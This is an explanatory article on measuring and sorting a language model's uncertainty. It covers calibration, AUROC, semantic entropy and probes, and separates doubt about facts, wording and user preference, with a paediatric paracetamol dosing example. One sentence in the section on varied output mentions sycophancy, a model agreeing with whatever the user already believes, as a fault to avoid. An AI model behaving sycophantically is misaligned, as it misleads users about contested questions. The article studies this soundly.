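# Sorting a language model's doubts by what they concern and what an error would cost

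## What uncertainty, calibration and stakes mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text, and any reply may be wrong. Uncertainty is the lack of a settled answer to something the reply depends on, such as whether a claim is true, which of two phrasings to use, or what the person asking wants. Researchers try to express it as a number from 0 to 1, called the confidence, which estimates how likely an answer is to be correct. Calibration is how closely that number matches how often the answers are right. Stakes are the consequences of someone acting on a wrong answer. They are separate from uncertainty, because an answer the system is nearly sure of could still put a child in hospital if it is wrong, while some of its greatest doubts may concern things that hardly matter.

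### How a model produces an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the process as a loop. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The program usually draws the token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers at different times.

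A setting called temperature controls how much chance comes in. The model first gives each token *i* a raw score *zᵢ*, and the program turns the raw scores into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) illustrates this with four tokens whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1 the formula gives them probabilities of about 0.64, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.02. At temperature 0.5 the leading token rises to 0.87, and at temperature 2 it drops to 0.45. At temperature 0, by convention, the program always takes the leading token. Many systems also cut off the unlikely tail before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps only the k likeliest tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to p, so that a top-p setting of 0.9 would drop the fourth token here and keep the other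 three.

There are two reasons not to read a token's probability as the chance that a claim is true. First, changing a setting raised the leading token's probability from 0.64 to 0.87 without changing the model's information about the world. Second, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treat a model as a probability distribution over whole texts, and one fact can appear in many texts. For example, "Kigali is the capital of Rwanda" and "The capital of Rwanda is Kigali", two sentences from the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), split the probability of a single answer between them. Each sentence may therefore have a low probability even when there is no doubt that Kigali is the capital.

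### Four sources of a confidence score

The most direct source of a confidence score is the probabilities of the answer's own tokens. The simplest method, described in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), multiplies them together. The product shrinks as answers get longer, though length alone does not make an answer false. Two tokens at 0.9 each give 0.81, and ten give 0.35. A common remedy is the geometric mean, which is 0.9 in both cases; *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives the formula. A token's probability also depends on the text before it, so the same answer can get one score after a bare question and another after a prompt that also asked for a confidence (Kim and Kang, *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, 2026). Anyone who reports a token score therefore has to say what text came before the answer. Token probabilities are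 often unavailable because, as Yang and colleagues note, many companies that offer a model only through an API do not release them.

Agreement among repeated samples can be measured without such access. A researcher puts the same question to the model several times, at a temperature above 0, and calculates what fraction of the replies match the most common one. In an example from *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), six of ten samples agree, so the score is 0.6. Yang and colleagues estimate that some methods that generate several replies use 2 to 20 times as much computation as an ordinary reply, or more. Someone must also decide when two differently worded replies count as the same answer. Semantic entropy addresses this problem by measuring the spread of the samples over distinct meanings. *Annotation-Efficient Universal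 Honesty Alignment* (2025) observes that agreement does not guarantee truth. A model that has picked up a popular misconception can repeat it in all ten samples. Disagreement can mislead too, since ten different replies to "tell me a joke" don't indicate a problem.

A third approach is to ask the model how confident it is. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) prompts the model to reply with only a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 that its guess is correct, then uses a script to extract the number. Models can also express confidence in phrases such as "highly likely", which researchers have to convert into numbers before checking them against results. Stated confidence is easy to misunderstand because a figure such as "0.8" is itself text, generated token by token like the answer, and nothing forces it to match the model's token probabilities.

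P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct. In the version by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, the model first answers a question. A new prompt then repeats the question, shows the answer as a "proposed answer" and offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. The researchers ignore which option the model would write and read off the probability of the option True. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* asks for a single word and adds a correction for probability that leaks to other tokens:

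confidence = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

If "True" gets 0.60, "False" gets 0.20 and stray tokens share the rest, the score is 0.75. With this method, the many wordings of an answer no longer split the probability, because the question now has two possible replies of one token each. But it requires the token probabilities and relies on the model to judge its own answer.

### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Suppose a system answers 200 questions, using only four levels of confidence. The numbers in this table are invented.

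| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 68 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 40 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The system is calibrated at 0.55, overconfident at 0.75 and 0.95, and underconfident at 0.25. The calibration error condenses the table into one number, the average gap, in which each row counts in proportion to its answers:

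(80 × 0.10 + 60 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.00 + 20 × 0.15) / 200 = 0.07

The calculation ignores the sign of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. By contrast, average confidence over all 200 answers (0.74) differs from the overall share correct (0.70) by only 0.04, because there the underconfident row partly cancels the overconfident ones.

Real confidence scores rarely take only four values, so researchers group similar scores into bins. Kim and Kang use ten bins of equal width by default, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each. The two schemes can give somewhat different calibration errors for the same answers. Both measure calibration over groups of answers. A single wrong answer at 95% confidence does not show that a system is miscalibrated, because a calibrated system gets five in every hundred such answers wrong.

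### Why ranking is a different property

Scores can also be judged by how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so it is "indifferent to calibration", as Kadavath and colleagues put it in their glossary.

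Suppose two systems score the same ten answers, seven of which are correct. The first gives 0.98 to each correct answer and 0.88 to each wrong one. Its AUROC is 1 because every correct answer outranks every wrong one, but it is badly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.28. A user who takes 0.88 at face value expects nearly nine in ten such answers to be right, and none of them is. The second system gives 0.70 to all ten answers. Its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because identical scores can't be used to find the three mistakes.

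The system that ranks well is easier to repair. Recalibration, which uses labelled examples to adjust confidence scores so that they match observed frequencies, could map 0.98 to 1 and 0.88 to 0, making the scores calibrated while keeping their ranking. It cannot help the system that always reports 0.70, because that system gives right and wrong answers the same score. The Brier score can hide this difference because it combines ranking and calibration in a single figure. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), and lower is better. The system that ranks perfectly scores 0.23, and the one that cannot rank at all scores 0.21.

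Which property matters depends on the use. An editor with time to check three answers out of ten needs only a good ranking. Someone deciding whether a particular answer is safe to give needs calibration, because they compare the confidence with a threshold set by how much harm an error would do. If a wrong answer loses three times what a correct one gains, the threshold is 0.75, and the system with perfect ranking would give out all three of its wrong answers, each at 0.88 confidence.

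### Two questions to ask of any doubt

Such a threshold depends on how serious an error would be, which a confidence score does not measure. For any doubt, we therefore have to ask separately how likely the model is to be wrong and how serious the error would be.

Asking what would settle a doubt points to where the missing information is. A doubt about fact would be settled by learning something about the world other than what the user wants. A doubt about preference would be settled by learning what the user means or wants. A doubt about wording is between phrasings that say the same thing for the purpose at hand, so it usually does not need settling. The machine-learning literature more often divides uncertainty into epistemic, which comes from missing knowledge, and aleatoric, which comes from randomness or variability in the data. Yang and colleagues give the toss of a fair coin as an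 example of aleatoric uncertainty, because no further information improves on a prediction of 50%. This division is less helpful for an ambiguous request. More training data may not help reveal which of two meanings the user had in mind, but the user could clear it up in one word.

The stakes are how much worse things go if the system acts on a wrong answer than if it does not act on it. Severity is the harm done by an error that has already happened, measured on a stated scale. Kalai and colleagues contrast inventing a meaning for an acronym with inventing an elevator's capacity limit. Both are factual errors, but only the second can injure people. They add that overstating the capacity on a sign is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student, so the harm depends on what someone will do with the answer as well as on the subject.

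### One question, four doubts

A parent asks a model how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) to give a 12 kg child. The model may be unsure of several things at once.

One is the dose of paracetamol per kilogram of a child's weight. bpacnz, a New Zealand publisher of guidance for prescribers, gives it as 15 mg per kilogram every four to six hours, and at most 60 mg per kilogram in a day, with lower limits for heavy children so that they never exceed the adult dose. Parents in Britain mostly do not calculate this. *Paracetamol* (2011), a notice in the bulletin *Drug Safety Update*, explains that hospitals dose by weight as standard, while packets for home use go by age because weighing and calculating is not always practical for parents. The dose per kilogram is in any reference work, but getting it wrong is dangerous. According to bpacnz, mistakes in paracetamol dosing are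 the leading cause of acute liver failure in children in New Zealand.

The model may also be unsure when paracetamol first went on sale, a date it might mention in passing. This too is a doubt about fact, but a wrong date would harm nobody. If the model is unsure whether the parent wants prose or a list, its doubt is about preference, and a wrong guess would be just as harmless.

The right volume also depends on which bottle the parent has. *Paracetamol for children (Calpol)*, a page from Britain's NHS, lists two strengths of syrup, 120 mg in 5 ml for children up to five and 250 mg in 5 ml for those aged six and over. A 12 kg child needs 180 mg, which is 7.5 ml of the weaker syrup. A household with an older sibling may have only the stronger one, and 7.5 ml of that contains 375 mg, about twice the right dose. Four such doses in a day would come to 125 mg per kilogram, and the maximum is 60.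 The opposite mistake is milder. If a parent gives 3.6 ml of the weaker syrup, which would be the right volume of the stronger one, the child gets less than half a dose and will probably have a bad night.

The strength of the syrup is technically a fact about the world, but it concerns the user's situation, so no reference work contains it. The model can learn it only by asking the user, as it would with a preference. The table therefore sorts the four doubts by where the answer can be found.

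| | An error costs little | An error costs much |
|---|---|---|
| **A reference work can settle it** | The year paracetamol first went on sale | The dose per kilogram |
| **Only the parent can settle it** | Prose or a list | The strength of the syrup in the house |

Each row has an entry in both columns, so a rule such as "be careful about facts and relaxed about the rest" would spend effort on the date and miss the bottle. The pattern would hold even if the syrup counted as a fact. If the parent writes "how much can she have?", they may mean a single dose (180 mg) or the whole day's total (720 mg). This doubt is purely about what the user means, yet a parent who mistakes the daily total for a single dose gives four times the right dose at once. Even wording can affect safety here. "7.5 ml" and "one and a half teaspoons" name the same volume, but bpacnz wants caregivers to measure with a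 syringe and never with a household spoon, and the second phrasing could encourage them to use a spoon.

A confidence score doesn't show which cell of the table a doubt belongs in, because a date and a dose can both score 0.6. It may also miss the most dangerous doubt. If ten samples all assume the weaker syrup, they could all give 7.5 ml and produce an agreement score of 1.0, even though the syrup's strength is in doubt.

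## Telling doubt about facts from doubt about wording

Suppose a model is asked for a child's dose and replies "7.5 ml" one time and "7.5 millilitres" the next. Both replies mean the same thing. If the second reply is "3.6 ml" instead, at most one of the two is right. Token probabilities can look similar in both cases, because the model has more than one likely way to continue in each. Semantic entropy can distinguish the two cases because it measures only the spread over meanings.

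### Why token probabilities mix the two doubts

A model may split its probability between two wordings of the same answer, as with the two sentences about Kigali, or between different answers because it is unsure which is correct. Token probabilities alone do not show which kind of split has occurred. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy to distinguish them.

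Entropy puts a number on this kind of spread. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

It is 0 when one outcome is certain, 1 when two are equally likely and 2 when four are.

A model asked for the capital of France might answer "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, which gives an entropy of 1.36 bits. If the second answer were "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", with the same probabilities, the entropy over wordings would still be 1.36 bits. The entropy over meanings would be only 0.47 bits, because the two Paris answers would count as one with probability 0.9. The example comes from Kuhn and colleagues, who use natural logarithms and so get 0.94 and 0.33.

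### The method step by step

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that entail each other in both directions.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups.

For the first step, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, draw ten answers at temperature 1. They also draw one at temperature 0.1, which they treat as the model's actual answer. The score is meant to predict whether that answer is correct.

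The second step needs a test of whether two answers mean the same thing. A strict test requires each answer to entail the other, which means that each must be true whenever the other is. "Canberra, which lies inland" entails "Canberra", but not the reverse, so this test keeps them apart. The test has to include the question, because "Canberra" is not a claim on its own, but in reply to "What is the capital of Australia?" it means "The capital of Australia is Canberra". A second model makes these judgements, either a small one trained to classify pairs of sentences, such as DeBERTa, or a general language model with a suitable prompt. The program takes the answers one by one, compares each with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. Kuhn and colleagues checked DeBERTa's judgements against 300 answers they had labelled by hand, and it was right on 92.7%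 of them in one set of questions and 95.5% in another.

In the third step, the probability of a group *c* is the sum over the answers *s* in it:

p(c) = Σ p(s), for all s in c

Ten samples do not cover everything the model could write, so the program rescales these sums to add up to 1. The semantic entropy is then −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c).

When a company does not release token probabilities, the third step can use counts instead. A group with six of the ten samples gets a probability of 0.6. Farquhar and colleagues call this variant discrete semantic entropy.

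### A worked example

A researcher asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times and gets five wordings, each of them twice.

| Answer | Samples | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 2 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra" | 2 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 2 | Canberra |
| "Sydney" | 2 | Sydney |
| "It's Sydney" | 2 | Sydney |

Five equally common wordings have an entropy of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Grouping leaves two meanings, Canberra with six samples and Sydney with four, and their entropy is

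−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4) = 0.97 bits

The remaining 1.35 bits are doubt about wording alone, which we can calculate directly. The Canberra group has three equally common wordings, which gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The Sydney group has two, which gives 1 bit. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.6 × 1.58 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.35 bits.

The two parts always add up to the total. Each wording *w* has one meaning *m*, so its probability is p(m) × p(w | m), the probability of the meaning times the share of that wording among answers with that meaning. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over all answers gives

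H(wordings) = H(meanings) + Σ p(m) H(wordings | m)

If all ten samples had named Canberra, still in five equally common wordings, the total would again be 2.32 bits, but all of it would come from doubt about wording. We therefore can't tell from the total alone whether a model consistently names Canberra or names Sydney four times in ten.

Counts are a rough substitute for probabilities. Suppose the token probabilities are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.06 for the three Canberra wordings, and 0.03 and 0.01 for the two Sydney wordings. The groups sum to 0.36 and 0.04, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.47 bits instead of the 0.97 that counts give. The two estimates would converge with enough samples, but neither can include a meaning that is never sampled. If a model gives a wrong answer 5% of the time, ten samples will miss it about 60% of the time, which may be tolerable for a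 trivia question but not for a question about a drug dose.

### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of open models, in sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, which the models had to answer from memory, and CoQA, which came with a passage to consult. They counted an answer as correct if it overlapped enough with the reference answer. For the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, higher than both entropy over wordings and P(True).

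On TriviaQA, much of this came from the number of different meanings. Ten samples contained 1.89 meanings on average when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong, and the count alone gave an AUROC of 0.79. On CoQA the averages were closer, at 1.27 and 1.77, and the count alone gave an AUROC of 0.66.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on 400 questions from each of five collections, including life sciences and school mathematics. The models answered in full sentences, which leave more room for variation in wording, and GPT-4 compared the answers with the reference answers. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and collection, the AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal states. The counting variant did about as well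 as the full method.

The difference of 0.10 between semantic entropy and entropy over wordings best measures what the grouping achieves. One question asks which sector of construction covers refineries, mills and power generation. LLaMA 2 named the industrial sector every time, in differently worded sentences. Entropy over wordings marked the answer as suspect, but semantic entropy did not.

### Comparisons on newer models

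Those models are now long out of date. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) compared three estimators on TriviaQA, using small models from 2024 and 2025. One was a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, used here to predict whether an answer is correct. These are their AUROC values.

| Model | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Probe for correctness |
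|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy does about as well here as it did on OPT and still beats P(True) on three of the four models. The probe beats both in every case, the opposite of what Farquhar and colleagues found. Their classifier used only the final internal state and was trained on 400 examples per collection, which may have limited its performance.

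Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) report a much less favourable result in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*. They tested three text-only models and three that also read images, each on three datasets, with 20 samples per question. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.610. Averaging the entropy of the next-token probabilities over a single reply did better, at 0.640, even though that score doesn't separate wording from meaning.

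Hoche and colleagues attribute this to the test of sameness. They gave the usual entailment models pairs of correct answers of unequal length, such as a three-word reply naming Paris and a full sentence making the same claim. The average similarity was 0.29, on a scale where 1 means the same. General-purpose sentence encoders made the opposite mistake, averaging 0.91 for pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact. When the test fails to match equivalent answers, the semantic entropy includes doubt about wording again. If the test did not recognise "It's Canberra" as the same answer as "Canberra", the ten Australian samples would fall into groups of four, two and four. The semantic entropy would rise from 0.97 to 1.52 bits, and the extra 0.55 would look like doubt about the capital.

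They then trained a replacement on answers sampled from a language model, labelling two correct answers to the same question as a match and a correct and an incorrect answer as a mismatch. Changing only this test of sameness raised the average for semantic entropy to 0.726, and its TriviaQA score from 0.577 to 0.840. Other ways of summarising the same comparisons reached about 0.76, so the summary matters too, though less than the comparison. The low starting point does not show that the 2024 method works poorly, because Farquhar and colleagues had used GPT-3.5 rather than a small classifier to judge entailment for full-sentence answers.

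The models in these two comparisons all have about eight billion parameters or fewer, so it is still unclear how semantic entropy ranks against competing methods on the largest models of 2026.

### Mistakes that repeat

If all ten samples give Sydney as the answer, the semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten gave Canberra. Farquhar and colleagues say they set out to detect only "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may give the correct protein variant in one sample and a neighbouring variant in the next. The method can't detect a misconception that the model learned from its training text.

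*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy barely separated wrong answers from right ones on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. With five samples per question, the mean entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and the AUROC was 0.58, where chance is 0.5. Probes of the internal states scored between 0.77 and 0.92. In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) used semantic entropy to decide which questions a small model should hand over to a larger one. One of his small models, Gemma3-1B, repeated the same wrong answers so consistently that the entropy stayed near zero and couldn't be used to choose which questions to hand over. His tests had only 20 to 50 questions each, so this result is mainly an illustration.

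Entropy can also be misleading. *Empirical Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models for Science* (Wagle, Munikoti and colleagues, 2023) found higher uncertainty scores on correct answers than on wrong ones in a small model that retrieves scientific papers. The study collected answers with beam search, which looks for the most likely texts instead of sampling at random, so the finding may not apply to the standard method.

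A more basic reason not to read low entropy as high confidence is that semantic entropy describes the whole set of answers, not any one of them. Six samples for Sydney and four for Canberra would give the same 0.97 bits as four for Sydney and six for Canberra. Semantic density, a related score described in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), instead measures how closely the samples gather around the answer the system is about to give. Semantic entropy is also measured in bits, so it can't be compared with a confidence threshold such as 0.75 until someone converts it into confidence using questions with known answers, as Hoche and colleagues did before they measured calibration error.

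### When two answers count as the same

The two-way test puts "in the 1880s" and "1884" in different groups, because the year entails the decade but the decade doesn't entail the year. With six samples of one and four of the other, the semantic entropy is 0.97 bits, as high as for the same split between Canberra and Sydney. The two answers don't disagree if the question was which decade a bridge dates from, but if it was which year, the vaguer answer may well be a sign of doubt. Farquhar and colleagues report a similar case. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes gave 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The method flagged the answer as a confabulation, although for most purposes the two agree.

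A looser test creates the opposite problem, because it can put contradictory answers in the same group. For short answers, Farquhar and colleagues sometimes accepted entailment in one direction, provided that neither answer contradicted the other. Under that rule, "1884" and "1887" can both join a group that began with "in the 1880s", since the program compares each new answer only with the group's first member.

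Kernel language entropy grades how close sampled answers are in meaning instead of sorting them into same and different. As *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it gives each pair of answers a weight equal to the number of directions in which entailment holds. A paraphrase gets two, "1884" and "in the 1880s" get one, and a contradiction gets zero. This reduces the error but doesn't settle whether the user needed the year. Including the question in the comparison addresses that more directly, but it accounts for only a small part of the gain that Hoche and colleagues report. When they retrained one version without the question, its average AUROC fell from 0.759 to 0.742.

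Whether two answers count as the same depends on the purpose, so the method can also discard a difference that matters. It would group "7.5 ml" with "one and a half teaspoons" and calculate an entropy of zero, although the choice between them can affect the dose a child gets.

### Replies with many claims, and questions with many answers

A biography makes dozens of claims, so two versions of it never match in full. Comparing them sentence by sentence does not help much, because one version may cover the person's family where the other covers their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested each claim separately. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split the text into 150 claims, 45 of which were wrong. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the claim's score was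 the average semantic entropy over the six questions.

The procedure had a higher AUROC than P(True) or asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was likely to be true. But it requires 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 for 21 short texts, and the researchers say its main source of error is the automatically written questions.

A question with several right answers can raise semantic entropy even when the model has no doubt about the facts. Asked to name a moon of Jupiter, a model might say Io, Europa, Ganymede and Callisto equally often. The semantic entropy is then 2 bits, twice as high as in the Australian example, although every answer is correct. An ambiguous question can have the same effect if some samples answer one reading and some the other. The method therefore separates doubt about wording from everything that makes answers differ in meaning. Those differences in meaning reflect doubt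 about fact only when the question is clear and has a single right answer.

Some papers call this openness "semantic uncertainty". Dakhmouche and colleagues define the term as the range of meanings and continuations that a prompt allows, and contrast it with "factual uncertainty", which concerns whether the content is true. Kuhn and colleagues use "semantic uncertainty" for doubt about which meaning the answer should have. A model that wavers between Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia is therefore semantically uncertain in Kuhn's sense but factually uncertain in Dakhmouche's. More knowledge would settle that doubt, but it would not remove the openness in the example of Jupiter's moons. The claim that "semantic uncertainty does not go away with more knowledge" therefore makes sense under Dakhmouche's definition but can be wrong under Kuhn's, so readers need to check which definition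 a paper uses before they compare its results with those of other papers.

### Cheaper estimates from internal states

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tried to get the same information from a single reply, to avoid the extra computation of repeated sampling. A model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, at each token as it writes. For each training question, the researchers stored a hidden state, drew ten samples to calculate the semantic entropy, and labelled the entropy high or low. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the label from the hidden state. Training this probe requires sampling but no correct answers, and afterwards the probe adds almost no computation to a reply.

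For short answers, the probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. They worked nearly as well on the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. A system could therefore look something up, or decline to answer, without first producing a doubtful reply. Kossen and colleagues also added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had not been trained on such passages.

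These probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness when the test questions resembled the training questions. On unfamiliar collections of questions, they did better by 2 to 11 points of AUROC, on a scale of 100. Drawing the samples still worked better than either kind of probe.

A probe of this kind predicts entropy, so it also misses mistakes the model repeats. A probe trained on correctness can learn to flag them, since its labels mark them as wrong. But someone has to supply the right answers. Kossen and colleagues also suspect that such a probe may partly learn which topics a model is good at, which would explain why it did worse on new topics.

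## Doubt about what the user wants

The question "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has two correct answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. If a model's samples split between the two, its semantic entropy is high, but looking up the casts may not help. The model may already know both answers and be unsure only about which film the user means.

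### Three kinds of doubt about preference

The *Jungle Book* question has more than one reading. Sometimes the request is clear but the model does not know the user's taste. On some questions, reasonable people disagree, so no answer is correct.

| | Example | What would settle it | What usually fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Several readings** | Which *Jungle Book*? | The user says which they meant | Ask, or answer each reading |
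| **Unknown taste** | "Suggest a birthday cake for my family" | The user says, or reacts to a suggestion | Choose a default and say so, or offer options |
| **Reasonable disagreement** | Should a city ban cars from its centre? | Nothing that the user or a reference work can supply | Set out the positions |

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) sorts ambiguous questions by what makes them ambiguous. The user may have left out the time ("Who was the president?"), the country (a television series that starts on different dates in the United States and Britain) or the scale ("Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could mean a continent, a front or a single battle). When a question has only two readings, one reply can often cover both. The parent who asks "how much can she have?" could be given both the single dose and the daily maximum. "Who was the president?" has too many readings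 to cover in one reply, so the model has to ask which one the user means, or pick the most likely one and say so.

A request for a cake can be clear and still leave open whether the family would prefer lemon or coffee. The user may not know either until they see a suggestion, so a default or a short list is often more useful than a question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) notes that acting directly may be best if the user can easily correct the result. The user can easily reject a suggested flavor but can't easily undo an order the model has already placed.

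Measurements of air quality and shop takings would inform the debate about cars, but two people who accept every measurement can still weigh clean air against convenience differently. Asking the user which side they favour wouldn't settle the question either, because it would only tell the model what they would like to hear. Setting out the positions suits disagreements of this kind, but it doesn't suit every dispute. The shape of the Earth, for example, is a question of fact even though some people deny that it is round.

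*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026), the source of the *Jungle Book* example, proposes a test for telling an ambiguous question from one the model can't answer. The model is prompted several times to list every plausible answer. For each answer, it rewrites the question so that only that answer fits, then answers the rewritten question several times. Holloway passes if the model reliably gives his name when asked "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film?" A guess that fits no version of the film should fail. The system has reason to ask the user what they meant if several answers pass, and to abstain if none does. Of the methods compared, this one recovered the set of valid answers best in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset.

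The test detects only readings the model has learned. A model that has never learned about the 1967 film will name Johansson every time. As Tang and colleagues argue, such a model has no alternative to act on, but a user who meant the older film still gets a wrong answer without warning, just as the parent does when every sample assumes the weaker syrup.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The division into epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, or missing knowledge and chance, does not match the division into fact and preference.

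| | Learning more would settle it | Chance decides it |
|---|---|---|
| **Fact** | The capital of Australia | How a fair coin will land |
| **Preference** | Which cake a family likes best | What someone who orders on a whim will want tomorrow |

The cake comes from Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*. They call uncertainty epistemic if an experiment can reduce it, and a question to the user counts as an experiment. Its value in bits is the expected information gain:

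gain = H(before) − average H(after)

If the user is equally likely to want vanilla, almond, lemon or coffee, the entropy is 2 bits. A question whose answer always rules out two of the four gains 1 bit and leaves 1 bit. Asking anyone how a fair coin will land gains nothing. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that someone who knew the coin's complete physical state could predict the toss better than chance. Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric therefore depends on what we can find out.

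Some researchers label ambiguity aleatoric because it lies in the question and not in the model. Hou and colleagues (2024) do so, although their method measures how much clarifying the question would reduce the uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible by definition. The label matters in practice because a system that treats an ambiguous question as a matter of chance has no reason to ask the user what they meant.

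Reasonable disagreement about the car ban fits in neither column, because no experiment can remove it and it does not come from chance. One could survey the public to predict what a randomly chosen resident would say, but the user did not ask for that.

### When varied output is a fault

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) reviews research on how much models' outputs vary, and argues that the task determines whether variation is good or bad. If someone asks for the capital of France, any answer other than Paris is wrong, but a novelist who asks for ten plots wants ten different ones. If the model returns the same plot ten times, its samples agree perfectly but the novelist has nothing to choose from. This failure is common in the studies the paper reviews. Some found that a model's stories repeat the same plot elements in different words, and others found that separately trained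 models converge on similar ideas.

One request can call for both consistency and variety. In Dhingra's example, a user asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The facts about drug interactions and safe doses should be the same in every reply, while the suggested treatments should cover a wide range. A single measure of spread over whole replies could rise either because the model suggested physiotherapy one time and medication the next, which is harmless, or because it gave two different maximum doses for the same drug.

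Variety between replies also helps little when a user reads only one of them. If a model argues for the car ban in half its samples and against it in the other half, the samples together reflect the disagreement, but each user sees only one side. On a contested question, the reply itself has to present the different views. Dhingra describes the aim as covering the plausible viewpoints supported by evidence, and warns against sycophancy, in which the model agrees with whatever the user already believes.

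### Preferences that change

A model that remembers earlier conversations may also have stored a preference that no longer holds. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respond differently depending on whether a preference is established, uncertain or revised. In one example, a user says she prefers savoury food, later mentions exploring local bakeries, and finally says she has come to enjoy something sweet.

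Language models wrote the 2,939 test conversations (25,006 turns), playing both the assistant and 250 fictional users in five languages. Each user had a plan that covered 10 to 14 sessions and set in advance when any preference would change. The researchers worked out which of the three states applied at each turn by combining the plan with labels from three language models, which judged how clearly the user had revealed each preference.

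To decide what counts as an appropriate reply, the researchers first distinguished five strategies: acting on the known preference, asking for missing information, confirming that a preference still holds, offering options, and updating after contrary evidence. Three annotators then read each of 500 dialogues and chose between replies that used different strategies. When a preference was established, they chose acting on it 90.4% of the time. When it was uncertain, they chose confirming (28.4%), asking (27.0%) and offering options (26.6%) about equally often, and acting on it only 8.5% of the time. When the user had revised the preference, they chose acting on the old one only 6.2% of the time. The researchers used these results to define which strategies are appropriate in each state.

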